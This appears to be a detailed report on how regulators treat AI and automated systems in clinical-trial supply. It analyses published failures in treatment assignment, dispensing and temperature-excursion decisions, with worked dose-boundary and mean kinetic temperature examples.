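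The first day of the workshop was open, and the drafting group met in private on the second. EMA had invited academics and other regulators, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists a presenter from an industry association for every topic, including human oversight. These associations know how companies use the technology. They had also asked for the exclusion to be relaxed, so their assurances about guardrails deserve less weight than any failure data they brought.

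The timetable had already slipped before the workshop. In February EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but by 16 June the expected date was early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting of EU medicines regulators. The inspectors had aimed to send the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, according to their EMA work plan. On 4 November the annex was still a consultation draft, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The exclusion of generative AI is a proposal until the Commission publishes a final version, and it may well change.

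### Kit assignment falls under different rules

Annex 22 covers manufacturing, which includes packing and labelling trial kits, so it would apply to the label camera. Choosing which kit a patient receives is part of running the trial and falls under GCP. A sponsor could therefore face detailed expectations for a model that reads labels but only general ones for a model that assigns kits, although an assignment error may reach a patient sooner.

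EMA expects sponsors to validate an IRT in line with Annex 11, which the draft Annex 22 supplements. An inspector might therefore refer to Annex 22 if an IRT used a trained model to manage expiry dates or quarantine. This is an inference, since the draft does not mention clinical trials.

Regulators are drafting a separate GCP annex on computerised systems and expect a mature draft in late 2026, according to June minutes published by EMA. Guidance on AI in clinical development is further off. A concept paper was still being prepared in June, and the aim was to complete the guidance in 2027, according to notes from another meeting with industry, published by EMA (2026). A proposed EU law, the Biotech Act, would require EMA to produce AI guidance for both trials and manufacturing, but Parliament and the member states were still negotiating it in June.

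Besides its paper on IRTs, EMA has a general reflection paper on AI. According to the trade summary *New EMA Reflection Paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence*, it covers clinical trials and manufacturing and calls for a human-centred approach. The UK regulator requires organisations to include details of AI and machine learning in the dossier they submit before a GCP inspection, according to Pink Sheet's *AI/ML In Clinical Trials*.

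For now, a sponsor that wanted a trained model to assign kits would have only the general GCP principles on validation. A careful sponsor following them would probably test the model heavily, but they offer no guidance on the questions that the draft annex at least raises, such as how good the existing process is and whether the reviewers are catching any errors.

### The Purolea warning letter

FDA's clearest statement on reviewing the output of AI agents appears in a warning letter unrelated to clinical trials, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026). FDA sent the letter in April 2026, after inspecting the company in October 2025. Purolea, a small manufacturer in Michigan, made homeopathic drug products, including some that it labelled as relief for shingles and genital herpes.

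The company had told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's regulations. It had used them to create its drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which set out how to make each product. Nobody had adequately reviewed these documents to make sure they were accurate and met the manufacturing rules. FDA treated this as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), part of the regulation on the quality control unit.

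The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product of the right quality. When they pointed this out, the company said it had not known about the requirement because the AI agent's output had never included it. FDA recorded this as overreliance on AI.

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time of the letter. FDA wrote that if the company resumes production and uses AI for work under the manufacturing rules, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". This is stricter on approval than the European draft, which could let a well-tested model act without approval of each output. The two positions are still fairly close, because the European draft would not let a company use this kind of agent for critical work at all.

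The letter is weak evidence of how AI affects a competent manufacturer. The investigator also found insects and filth in the building, and the company released products without testing them for microbes. A firm in that state might have written poor procedures without AI. The letter also addresses only one company, and FDA based its demand on existing law and created no new rule for AI.

The exchange about process validation is still useful because the agent's error was an omission. A reviewer who reads a procedure line by line can find a wrong temperature, but may not notice a missing requirement unless they know the rules independently of the agent. An agent drafting the specification of an IRT could similarly leave out the protocol's rule for patients who restart treatment after a pause. Every sentence in the specification may still be correct, and a reviewer would have to go back to the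 protocol to find the gap.

### FDA's draft guidance and the principles shared with EMA

In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance sets out seven steps for judging whether a model is credible for one defined purpose rather than in general, starting by defining the question the model will help answer. The amount of evidence needed depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.

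A model has less influence when a person weighs its output alongside other information than when it decides alone, so adding a reviewer can reduce the evidence a company needs about the model. The European draft Annex 22 contains a similar trade-off. In both cases, the reduction is justified only if the reviewer actually weighs the other information.

FDA's draft guidance excludes AI that only makes operations more efficient and does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. That exclusion might cover a model that forecasts how many kits a depot needs, but it is very unlikely to cover one that sets patients' doses. In the June notes, EMA still referred to FDA's text as draft guidance, and even a final version would not bind companies.

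EMA and FDA also jointly published ten guiding principles for good AI practice in drug development in January 2026. The principles are brief and not legally binding, and they include human-centric design and a risk-based approach. Under the one most relevant to oversight, companies should assess the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. Such a test would show whether reviewers catch the model's errors, which neither the Annex 22 draft nor the Purolea letter requires anyone to check.

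### Does the EU AI Act reach trial supply?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which is binding law, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), override an output and stop the system. The article applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which will normally not include software that assigns or ships trial kits.

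A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I and needs assessment by an outside body. Annex I includes the law on medical devices but not the law on medicines. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. Those uses include recruiting staff, scoring credit and triaging emergency patients, but not trial supply.

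Dosing is the most likely exception, because software that works out a dose for an individual patient can be a medical device under EU law. If an IRT used a trained model for this and the device rules required an outside assessment, Article 14 could apply. It would not apply to an ordinary dose table, because the Act does not treat software that only follows rules written by people as AI. A sponsor might also invoke the Act's exemption for AI developed and used solely for scientific research, although a commercial IRT sold to many sponsors may not qualify. The official interpretation could still change, since the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is a consultation text.

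The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. Those for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and Annex I products until 2 August 2028, according to *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026), an article by the AI vendor IntuitionLabs. What the amendments mean for medicines regulation was still unclear in June, when the regulators' data group asked Commission staff to analyse the final text, according to EMA's minutes.

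## How do automated treatment assignment and dispensing go wrong?

In the best-documented failures of treatment assignment, staff or software followed incorrect instructions. A reversed code in one trial gave patients placebo instead of the drug, and a programming error in another assigned 60 patients to placebo. The packs looked alike, so the people treating these patients had little chance of noticing. Randomisation by hand has also gone badly wrong and has led journals to retract papers, so returning to paper lists would not solve the problem.

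Errors can enter at four points. Reference data, such as the list that links codes or kit numbers to treatments, may be wrong. The program may apply a wrong rule to correct data. Site staff may type in a wrong weight or disease stage. The software may choose the right kit, but a person may take a different one from the shelf. Where an error enters largely determines how many patients it reaches and who can notice it.

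Most of the published cases come from academic trials. A few of these trials tested a diet or a talking therapy, but they assigned patients in much the same way as drug trials.

### A reversed code in the NIRVANA trial

The NIRVANA trial tested nicotinamide riboside, a form of vitamin B3, in hospital patients who had Covid-19 and acute kidney injury. The body turns the compound into NAD+, which the trial measured in patients' blood. Some patients took capsules. For those who could not swallow, a pharmacist dissolved a powder and nurses gave it through a tube.

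*Findings and recommendations from a root cause analysis of a clinical trial* (Hamidi, Abbaas and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which patients assigned to the active drug received placebo, and vice versa. The trial's statistician prepared a randomisation list that used the codes A and B, emailed it to the site pharmacists, and confirmed with them that A was the active drug and B the placebo. The manufacturer's packing slip had the codes the other way round, but the statistician never saw it and was not in contact with the manufacturer.

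Patients on the powder got the right treatment because the unblinded pharmacists who dissolved it knew which compound they were handling. One site used mostly capsules and the other mostly powder, so at first the error seemed to affect only one site. One patient who came off a ventilator during the trial received both forms, and so got the active drug in one form and placebo in the other.

An unblinded project officer found the error after about six months, while reading draft tables for the data safety monitoring board, the committee that reviews results during a trial. At one site, NAD+ levels were unexpectedly high in the placebo group and low in the active group. By then the trial had enrolled 28 participants at two sites.

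The team stopped enrolment at once. An independent statistician compared the emails, labels, packing slips and dispensing logs with the randomisation list and found the mismatch. The team then corrected the key, retrained the pharmacists and checked what each patient had received. The funder and the investigators eventually agreed to end the trial and analyse the data they could still interpret.

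The discovery depended on a blood test that happened to show who was taking the drug. According to Hamidi and colleagues, nothing else could have revealed the error during the trial, which had no unblinded monitor and nobody checking the randomisation against the product. Many drugs can't be detected this way. *When randomisation goes horribly wrong* (Yelland, Lange and colleagues, 2025) mentions an anecdotal report of a double-blind trial in which reversed labels gave every participant the wrong treatment. The number and order of assignments looked normal, and the researchers found the error only when they were interpreting the final results. Yelland and colleagues recommend sending samples of each product to an independent laboratory before the trial opens, and suggest measuring something that ought to differ clearly between the groups, such as iron stores in a trial of iron supplements.

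NIRVANA distributed its list by email, and Hamidi and colleagues do not describe an IRT, but an IRT loaded with the same key would have produced the same error.

### What the NIRVANA investigation changed

The University of Texas at San Antonio Health Science Center, which led the trial, held five sessions between October 2024 and January 2025 to find the causes. Four academics from outside the trial ran the analysis, and the participants identified 17 causes. The direct cause was the mismatch between the key and the labels, which happened because the statistician and the manufacturer had not communicated. A deeper cause was that the trial had no procedure for obtaining, packing and supplying the drug, or for randomisation.

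The university's research leaders then settled on two causes above the level of the trial. The university had no way to ensure that research teams identified and controlled their critical steps. Its auditors also did not examine the central teams that coordinate multicentre trials, so nobody independent had checked whether this team was ready to start.

The new measures address both gaps. Before accepting funding, the university is to identify trials that its own investigators lead and that carry more than minimal risk. An experienced trialist then goes through the critical steps with the investigator, and the protocol template includes a prompt for the team to write down how it will control those steps. Audits now also cover coordinating teams, and high-risk trials are assessed before they enrol anyone.

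These measures are deliberately general, because the next serious failure may have nothing to do with drug codes. But they leave a lot to the experienced colleague's judgement. Hamidi and colleagues think a rehearsal might have exposed the mismatch if the whole team had walked an imaginary patient through enrolment, randomisation and dosing with the codes revealed, but the university does not require one. It will also be hard to tell whether the new measures work. Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge that several years without another such error would prove little, because these errors are so rare.

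Other institutions probably have similar gaps. Hamidi and colleagues cite an assessment in which 23 academic medical centres rated their own trial management at an average of 2.54 out of 5, below the 3 needed to count as having standardised procedures.

### Faults in the program

A program can also assign patients wrongly even when all its data are correct. The best-known cases involve adaptive randomisation, in which each new patient's chance of getting a treatment depends on the patients who came before. These schemes often need custom code, which Yelland and colleagues consider a major source of risk.

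The TANDEM trial tested a talking therapy for people with chronic lung disease and symptoms of anxiety or depression. Its online system was supposed to assign 1.25 patients to the therapy for every patient assigned to usual care. It used minimisation, which favours the assignment that keeps the two groups similar, in this case in mood, breathlessness and smoking. Taylor, Sohanpal and colleagues (2023), in *Tailored psychological intervention for anxiety or depression in COPD (TANDEM)*, report that the first 69 assignments were close to the planned ratio, but the ratio for the next 70 was about 5 to 1. That ratio puts about 58 of the 70 patients in the therapy group, compared with about 39 at the planned ratio.

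The team moved the system to a new platform and assigned the remaining patients at 1:1 to bring the overall ratio back down. Yelland and colleagues attribute the fault to a programming error and say the trial ended at its intended ratio. That is slightly inaccurate, since the final groups of 242 and 181 give a ratio of 1.34:1.

No single assignment in TANDEM looked wrong, because any patient could properly have gone to either group. The fault was visible only in the running count of patients assigned to each group, which could have given a fairly early warning. Even if each assignment had been an independent draw at the planned odds, 20 or more of 24 patients would have gone to the therapy group only about 4 times in 1,000.

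In a blinded drug trial, site staff cannot keep such a count. *Placebo-Controlled Randomized Trial of Adjuvant Imatinib Mesylate* (DeMatteo, Ballman and colleagues, 2009) compared the cancer drug imatinib with placebo in patients who had had a gastrointestinal stromal tumour removed. The trial, ACOSOG Z9001, used a "biased coin", a chance assignment weighted towards the group with fewer patients so far. According to Yelland and colleagues, a programming error made the assignment non-random for 60 patients and gave them all placebo, although the trial was supposed to offer them a chance of the drug. The investigators left these patients out of the analysis and had to extend recruitment by three months.

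A large trial can recover from an assignment error if someone finds it in time. ISIS-2 tested two treatments in 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. For two months, a programming error assigned too many patients to receive both placebos. The team corrected the error, and the groups were well balanced by the end of the trial.

### REMAP-CAP and a fault in the data feed

In REMAP-CAP, an error in the records of 28 patients changed the odds of assignment to each treatment for patients who enrolled later. One part of this international trial compared a seven-day course of the steroid hydrocortisone with no steroid in people with severe pneumonia. It used response-adaptive randomisation, in which statisticians analyse the results at intervals and raise the chance of assignment to the treatment that appears to be working better.

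*Effect of Hydrocortisone on Mortality in Patients with Severe Community-acquired Pneumonia* (REMAP-CAP Investigators, 2025) describes a coding error in a data file that one of the trial's database providers sent to the statisticians. The error swapped the recorded treatments of 28 European patients. The trial's own database and the screens at the patients' hospitals showed the correct assignments, but the statisticians used the faulty file in August 2021 to update the odds of being assigned each treatment. From then until November 2023, new patients without Covid-19 in this part of the trial were more likely to be assigned hydrocortisone than they should have been. The trial then stopped the comparison because hydrocortisone had met its criterion for futility, which means that a worthwhile benefit had become very unlikely. The error was discovered in February 2024.

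The final comparison had 536 patients on hydrocortisone and 122 in the control group. The error caused only part of this imbalance. The Bottom Line's *REMAP CAP*, a summary on a medical review website, notes that about a third of the hydrocortisone patients were at sites that offered no control group. At the sites that offered both, the numbers were 339 and 116. The investigators say they cannot easily work out how much of the imbalance came from the error.

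By day 90, 15.0 per cent of the hydrocortisone group had died, compared with 9.8 per cent of the control group. That difference may be due to chance, and the investigators are confident that the error did not invalidate their conclusion about the drug. But they could not rule out that hydrocortisone caused harm, so the error may have harmed the extra patients who received it.

Unequal group sizes would not have been an obvious warning here, because response-adaptive randomisation is meant to produce them. The trial now sends its data through one coordinating centre, where several experienced data managers check any change to the code. It has also capped how far the odds can move away from balance, and returns to balanced odds if too much time passes between analyses. The cap is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it limits the damage from undetected errors.

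Some software faults are much easier to notice because they stop the process. Yelland and colleagues describe a researcher who switched on a randomisation module with its built-in template list, which held only a few assignments. When the list ran out, the system could not randomise the next patient, and the trial's statistician soon heard about it. Extending the list mid-trial was delicate.

### Dose tables and weights on a boundary

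A dose table can be wrong in the same way as a kit list, and mistakes are easiest to make at the boundary between two doses. Suppose a protocol gives 100 mg to patients under 60 kg, 150 mg to those from 60 kg to just under 80 kg, and 200 mg to those who weigh 80 kg or more. A programmer might write the rule for the middle dose as "more than 60" instead of "60 or more".

| Weight entered | Dose under the protocol | Dose from the faulty rule |
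|---|---|---|
| 59.9 kg | 100 mg | 100 mg |
| 60.0 kg | 150 mg | 100 mg |
| 60.1 kg | 150 mg | 150 mg |

A patient who weighs exactly 60 kg gets a third less drug than intended. A tester who tries 50, 70 and 90 kg will see the correct dose every time and approve the system. Many sites record weight in whole kilograms, which makes a recorded weight of exactly 60 kg more common than it would otherwise be. If 2 per cent of patients in a 500-patient trial have that recorded weight, the system will underdose ten people at every visit where their weight stays the same.

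The borderline tests that the European Medicines Agency asks for would expose this fault. Each test case should state the expected result in advance, and the tester should take that result from the protocol, not the programmer's specification. If a protocol amendment moves the boundary to 65 kg, the sponsor has to retest the table and decide whether the new rule applies to patients already in the trial.

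Rounding can cause an error even when the table and the program are both correct. For example, a patient weighs 59.6 kg, but the IRT accepts only whole kilograms, so the nurse types 60. The system then assigns 150 mg instead of the 100 mg the protocol specifies for patients under 60 kg. Testing the program can't show which dose is right unless the protocol specifies whether staff should round the weight first.

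### Wrong data typed in by users

Confusing pounds with kilograms can also produce a wrong dose. For example, if a field expects kilograms and a nurse enters 150 for a patient who weighs 68 kg (150 pounds), the patient gets 200 mg instead of 150 mg. A limit that rejects weights above 200 kg would accept this entry. Comparing it with the weight from the previous visit would catch the error, but this check isn't possible at the first visit.

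Data that users enter also affect which treatment a patient gets if the trial uses stratified randomisation, which has a separate list for each category of patient. A trial with two disease stages, three regions and two age groups would have twelve lists. EMA expects sponsors to test every combination to confirm that the system draws from the correct list. But if a user enters the wrong disease stage, even a system that passed these tests will draw from the wrong list for that patient.

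Yelland and colleagues describe a trial that tried to reduce unnecessary scans by sending feedback to general practitioners. The researchers intended to randomise whole practices, using separate lists for metropolitan and other areas. An administrative error recorded some doctors as metropolitan and their colleagues at the same address as non-metropolitan. This split almost 400 practices in two, and the halves were randomised separately. Some practices therefore had doctors in both groups, who could share what they had learned. The randomisation itself worked correctly, so testing the lists would not have revealed the error, but checking that each practice had only one region would have exposed it before the trial began.

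### From the screen to the shelf

Even when the IRT assigns the right kit, staff can pick up the wrong one or give the right one to the wrong patient. The University of Arizona's *Investigational Product Dispensing Errors* (2026), a guide for the university's trial staff, defines a dispensing error as giving out the wrong product, dose, formulation or quantity, or giving it to the wrong person or at the wrong time. The guide's instruction for preventing a repeat is for sites to have two staff members verify what they dispense before the patient takes it.

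Sometimes staff cause an error by correcting something that looks wrong. In a trial that Yelland and colleagues describe, the statistician had put the kit numbers out of sequence to protect the blind. The pharmacist noticed and sorted the list by kit number before allocating any treatment. This broke up the blocks, the short runs of assignments that keep the groups balanced as a trial fills. A researcher who knew that the numbers should not be in order saw that the first three were, and a senior statistician had the pharmacy go back to the original list. An IRT makes this mistake unlikely because it gives the pharmacist one kit number at a time and no list to sort, but someone can still pick up the box next to the right one.

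The most detailed account of what can go wrong at this stage is Zhang and colleagues' analysis of Peking University First Hospital, the Beijing hospital whose staff listed 44 possible failures and scored each for severity, occurrence and detectability. The score for a prescription that does not match the randomisation form works out as follows:

- Severity is 5, because the patient may take the wrong drug.
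- Occurrence is 3, which stands for once or twice a quarter.
- Detectability is 3, which means that routine checks are very likely to find the error.
- The risk score is 5 × 3 × 3 = 45.

Handing over the wrong drug scores 40 (5 × 2 × 4). The staff expected it to happen less often, one to three times a year, but to be harder to detect.

Each of these figures is the median of five ratings, from four frontline pharmacy staff and the person in charge of the pharmacy. The results are sensitive to small differences of opinion. If the median for occurrence had been 2 instead of 3, the mismatched prescription would have scored 30 and dropped from joint first place to ninth. The occurrence ratings also don't account for how many prescriptions the pharmacy fills.

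Zhang and colleagues classed 31 of the 44 failures as high-risk, mainly because of how they defined the term. They included roughly the top 70 per cent of scores, plus any failure with the maximum severity, so most of the list was bound to qualify. They regard the scores as less important than setting priorities and working on each failure.

The list includes an IRT failing to assign any drug, which scored 20, but not an IRT assigning the wrong kit. The omission is understandable because blinding hides that error from the pharmacist. A site's own risk analysis is therefore a good guide to mistakes made at the site, but not to mistakes in the software or its reference data.

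The hospital's team proposed scanning a barcode on each pack at dispensing, which should catch most cases where someone picks up the wrong box. But pharmacy staff stick the barcodes on by hand and may put one on the wrong pack, so Zhang and colleagues want staff to keep reading the label and use scanning as a second check.

### How randomisation by hand fails

PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet for preventing heart disease and strokes, had assignment errors of a kind that a central system can prevent. Each of its 11 recruiting sites worked by hand through a paper schedule with four columns of assignments, one for each combination of age group and sex. Some sites correctly used every entry. Others thought each row was for only one participant, so they used one entry and skipped the other three. One site missed the first page.

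Staff also changed the method without recording it. People who lived with a participant could join the trial on the same diet, and one investigator began assigning whole clinics instead of individuals. The problems emerged from a statistical study of more than 5,000 trials that looked for groups too similar or too different at the start to have been properly randomised. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the original 2013 paper and published a corrected version in 2018, and journals also retracted or corrected some of the trial's secondary papers.

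A central system would have prevented the misread columns and the skipped page, and it would have made an unrecorded switch to assigning whole clinics much harder. But it would have reproduced the imbalance caused by the badly designed schedule. Of the first 30 places for women, 14 were for the diet with olive oil, 10 for the control diet and only 6 for the diet with nuts, although the groups were meant to be equal. Every site received the same schedule, so the imbalance added up across sites.

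Manual methods also let staff choose who gets which treatment. In a trial of antibiotics for suspected sepsis, some ambulance staff opened sealed envelopes until they found one that assigned the patient to the antibiotic group. As a result, that group included 57 per cent of patients instead of half. The patients whom staff were keen to treat may have differed from the rest, which makes the comparison less trustworthy. An IRT that reveals an assignment only after staff have registered the patient makes this kind of selection much harder. Yelland and colleagues recommend a central electronic system wherever one is practical, and these cases strongly support that recommendation.

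### One-off slips and errors that repeat

Whether an error affects one patient or all of them also matters for the trial's result, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a share *m* of the patients in each group receives the other group's treatment, and that the drug works equally well in everyone. The difference that the trial measures is then:

Measured difference = (1 − 2*m*) × true difference

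If staff swap the treatments of 1 per cent of patients at random, the measured effect is still 98 per cent of the drug's true effect, although the mistake may seriously harm an individual patient. If the key is reversed for everyone, a helpful drug appears harmful by the same amount. If it is reversed for half the patients, as could happen in a trial that used capsules and powder equally, the measured effect is zero, and the sponsor might abandon a drug that works.

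A repeated error can be easier to correct in the analysis, if someone finds it. Yelland and colleagues point out that if every assignment in a trial were reversed, researchers could still analyse it without bias by swapping the groups back, although readers might reasonably doubt a trial with such a mistake. Scattered manual errors may be impossible to correct. In one trial that Yelland and colleagues describe, a staff member working down a list by hand skipped some entries and used others for several participants. The coordinator gave the duplicates new identity numbers but kept no record of which entry each had come from, so nobody could tell whether those participants had received their assigned treatment.

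People can also repeat an error, as the PREDIMED sites that misread the schedule did for one participant after another. But each site made its own mistakes, so comparing sites might have revealed them. An IRT applies the same rule at every site, so if the rule is wrong, every site may look equally normal.

Published error rates cover only part of the process. Zhang and colleagues cite studies of cancer treatment that found errors in 1.1 to 5.36 per cent of prescriptions. They also cite an analysis of medication error reports from trials at one cancer centre, in which 47 per cent of the errors began with prescribing and 6 per cent with dispensing. That analysis counted only reported errors, so its percentages probably understate mistakes that are hard to see, such as a wrong pack in a blinded trial.

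There is no comparable figure for software. Yelland and colleagues collected their cases from their own experience, the published literature and a database of retracted papers, which favours extreme failures. They also note that trials rarely disclose randomisation errors, and Hamidi and colleagues likewise found few published reports of errors in running trials. The cases show that serious software faults happen, but not how often, or whether an IRT makes fewer errors than people would.

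Software probably makes fewer faults than staff do, but each one is likely to affect more patients. If staff made a mistake with 1 per cent of kits, a trial that dispensed 1,000 kits would have about 10 errors. If an IRT instead had a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that affected all 1,000 kits, the average would still be 10 errors per trial, but 99 trials out of 100 would have none. A supply manager could work on dozens of trials without seeing such a fault, and could easily conclude that the software does not need checking.

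## How do automated shipment decisions go wrong?

Software that clears or blocks a delivery after a temperature excursion usually applies a fairly simple rule, such as a limit on hours above 8 °C. Most failures that companies and researchers describe involve the information the rule uses. The temperature record may be incomplete or belong to other kits, or the site may never have reported the excursion. Vendors say that automation cuts the wait for a decision from weeks to less than a day, but they have published very little about how often the decisions are right.

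### Handling an excursion by hand

The National Cancer Institute's *Investigational Product Temperature Excursions* (2024), a procedure that one office of this US government agency follows for its trials, shows how people make the decision without automation:

1. Staff at the pharmacy or depot separate the affected kits and mark them as not for clinical use.
2. They send the sponsor's pharmacy team a report with the dates, the duration, the highest or lowest temperature, the kits involved and any earlier excursions. They attach the temperature data.
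3. The pharmacy team goes back to the sender about any gaps or mistakes.
4. The team compares the excursion with the product's label and stability information, and asks the manufacturer for an opinion if necessary.
5. The team writes its decision on the report. It then tells the site to return the kits to stock, or asks the investigator and the manufacturer to agree what should happen to them.

The team has one business day to acknowledge a report, but the procedure sets no deadline for the decision. The University of Arizona's *Temperature Excursions & Storage Deviations* (2026) tells trial staff not to use, return or destroy the kits until the sponsor sends written instructions.

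A slow decision also causes problems further up the supply chain. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, sponsors often have to send replacement kits before they know whether they need them. If the original kits turn out to be usable, the site has too much stock, and some of it may expire.

### Handling it with software

Berlinger's *The value of implementing end-to-end temperature monitoring and assessment* describes automated temperature checks on shipments. Berlinger makes temperature loggers, and this is its own account of a cancer trial that the drug company Merck KGaA planned for 114 sites. The depot puts a logger in the box, and the IRT records which kits travel with it. When the box arrives, site staff plug the logger into a computer and upload its report. Berlinger's software compares the readings with the product's stability data, taking earlier journeys and storage into account.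 If the kits have exceeded their limits, the IRT quarantines them and the sponsor's quality staff decide whether patients may still receive them.

The IRT vendor IQVIA works with the same loggers. Its *Three Tactics to Streamline Supply Chain Logistics* (2023) describes a system that releases kits at once if their delivery had no excursion. If there was an excursion, the software checks the kits' total exposure and either approves or quarantines them. IQVIA notes that the sponsor's quality staff may review a rejection and decide that the drug is still usable. In this arrangement, people routinely see the kits that the software stopped but not the ones it released, so they are much more likely to correct an unnecessary rejection than a wrong release.

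Less integrated systems, such as Oracle's manual quarantine, rely on the user who receives the delivery to report whether a temperature monitor in the box went off. If the user misses the alarm, the kits go into stock.

### Adding up the time outside the range

Many automated systems rely on an allowance, which the trade calls a stability budget. It is the total time a kit may spend outside its labelled range before the sponsor considers it unfit for use:

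Remaining allowance = total allowance − all time already spent outside the range

Suppose a product must be refrigerated, but stability tests show it can spend a total of 24 hours between 8 and 25 °C. Packaging takes 6 of those hours, the transfer to a regional depot takes 5 and the journey to the site takes 9, which leaves 4. If the site's refrigerator then fails for 5 hours, the kit has exceeded its limit, although no single event lasted more than 9 hours.

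This method is crude because it counts an hour at 9 °C the same as an hour at 24 °C. It errs on the side of safety if the manufacturer tested the product at the top of the range. Another advantage is that time in a cold refrigerator does not reduce the hours already counted.

### Mean kinetic temperature

The other common calculation gives more weight to higher temperatures, because drugs degrade faster as they get warmer. Mean kinetic temperature (MKT) is the constant temperature that would have caused the same total degradation as the varying temperatures the product went through. Gautam, Rayamajhi and colleagues (2026), in *Vaccine Cold Chain Performance Across Seven Provinces and Two Seasons in Nepal*, use this formula:

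MKT = (Δ*H*/*R*) ÷ −ln{[*t*₁ exp(−Δ*H*/*RT*₁) + … + *t*ₙ exp(−Δ*H*/*RT*ₙ)] ÷ (*t*₁ + … + *t*ₙ)}

Here *T*₁ to *T*ₙ are the recorded temperatures in kelvins, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the times spent at each, and *R* is the gas constant. Δ*H* is the activation energy, which determines how strongly the rate of degradation responds to temperature. If the manufacturer's stability data are unavailable, the usual default is 83.144 kJ/mol, which makes Δ*H*/*R* 10,000 kelvins (Jenkins, Cancel and Layloff, 2022, *Mean kinetic temperature evaluations through simulated temperature excursions and risk assessment*).

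Take a refrigerated delivery that spends 46 hours at 5 °C and 2 hours at 25 °C:

- According to the formula, an hour at 25 °C does as much damage as 11.15 hours at 5 °C.
- The whole journey therefore does as much damage as 46 + 2 × 11.15 = 68.3 hours at 5 °C.
- That is 1.42 times the damage of 48 hours at a steady 5 °C.
- Degradation runs 1.42 times as fast as at 5 °C when the temperature is 280.9 K, so the MKT is about 7.8 °C.

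The delivery passes an 8 °C limit despite the spike. The result depends heavily on how much uneventful time goes into the average:

| Temperature record | Ordinary average | MKT |
|---|---|---|
| 22 hours at 5 °C, 2 hours at 25 °C | 6.7 °C | 9.8 °C |
| 46 hours at 5 °C, 2 hours at 25 °C | 5.8 °C | 7.8 °C |
| 166 hours at 5 °C, 2 hours at 25 °C | 5.2 °C | 5.9 °C |
| 46 hours at 5 °C, 2 hours at −5 °C | 4.6 °C | 4.8 °C |

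The last delivery in the table has the lowest MKT but may be the one that is ruined, because freezing can destroy some products and the formula counts cold only as slower degradation. Gautam and colleagues found an example among vaccines in Nepal's public immunisation programme. On the route with the best winter record, the vaccines were within 2–8 °C for 99.6 per cent of the time and had an MKT of 5.6 °C, but that route also had the study's coldest reading, −12.1 °C in a walk-in cold room. A single freeze can irreversibly damage one of the two vaccines they tracked. The researchers could not tell whether this had happened, because they did not do the shake test that detects it. Software that uses MKT therefore needs a separate lower temperature limit.

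The default activation energy is another weak point. Gautam and colleagues give a typical range of 42 to 125 kJ/mol. The 48-hour example has an MKT of 6.5 °C at the low end of that range and 9.8 °C at the high end. The same delivery could therefore pass or fail depending on a figure that most users of the software will never see. For some products, no single figure works at every temperature. Antibodies in solution clump in a way that fits the formula's assumptions from 5 to 40 °C but not above, according to *Long-term stability predictions of therapeutic monoclonal antibodies in solution using Arrhenius-based kinetics*.

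### What USP chapter 1079.2 allows

The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which publishes quality standards for medicines, released a chapter on using MKT to judge excursions, numbered 1079.2, in August 2025. Eupry's *USP 1079.2 explained*, a summary by a vendor of monitoring equipment, gives three limits for refrigerated products:

- The temperature may not exceed 15 °C.
- The excursion may not last more than 24 hours.
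- The MKT may not exceed 8 °C over a period of 24 hours that includes the excursion.

The worked example fails because it reached 25 °C and because its mean kinetic temperature over 24 hours is 9.8 °C. According to the logger company Sensitech, USP's definition of "controlled cold" storage also permits nothing below 2 °C.

Under these limits, a difference of 1 °C can change whether a product passes. Eupry gives the example of a truck that warms to 14 °C for six hours during a customs delay. If the product was at 5 °C for the other 18 hours, its mean kinetic temperature (MKT) is 8.3 °C and it fails, but if it was at 4 °C, its MKT is 7.8 °C and it passes.

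For products kept at room temperature, the chapter allows up to 40 °C for 24 hours if the mean kinetic temperature (MKT) stays at or below 25 °C over 30 days. Averaging over a month dilutes a short spike much more than averaging over a day. Including time in cold storage would dilute it further, but USP's *〈659〉 Packaging and Storage Requirements*, a proposed revision of a related chapter, notes that such time cannot offset an excursion outside the room-temperature range.

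Eupry's summary says that a company must document every excursion as a departure from requirements, even one that passes the mean kinetic temperature (MKT) calculation, and that the manufacturer makes the final decision. According to *USP revises Storage and Transport Chapters*, USP has also said that an organisation should use MKT only once while it holds a product and that the manufacturer must evaluate multiple excursions. Software that calculated a new MKT after every journey and released the kits each time would not follow that advice. *USP Publishes Summary of Comments on Chapter <1079.2> Regarding Mean Kinetic Temperature* reports that USP declined to set a general limit for repeated excursions, reasoning that they show a lack of control and that manufacturers should set their own limits.

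### Missing and shortened temperature records

All of these calculations need a complete temperature record, and loggers sometimes fail. Each shipment in the Nepalese study carried two loggers, but on one winter route an unexplained error corrupted the data on both, and the researchers could not recover it even with the manufacturer's help. In a Nigerian programme that sends polio specimens to laboratories, faulty or mishandled loggers contributed to 40 of the 163 excursions that staff investigated, according to *Enhancing acute flaccid paralysis surveillance system towards polio eradication*. Neither example involves trial drugs, so they show that loggers can fail but not how often this happens in trial supply.

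Site staff may also forget to upload temperature data from the loggers, supply managers on a panel organised by the IRT vendor Suvoda told Clinical Trials Arena. Packaging World's *Clinical trial experts save over 1 million with new temperature tracing*, an older company account, reports that compliance rose by 15 per cent to 99.69 per cent once loggers sent their data more automatically. If compliance means obtaining the logger's data, those data were previously missing for roughly one delivery in seven.

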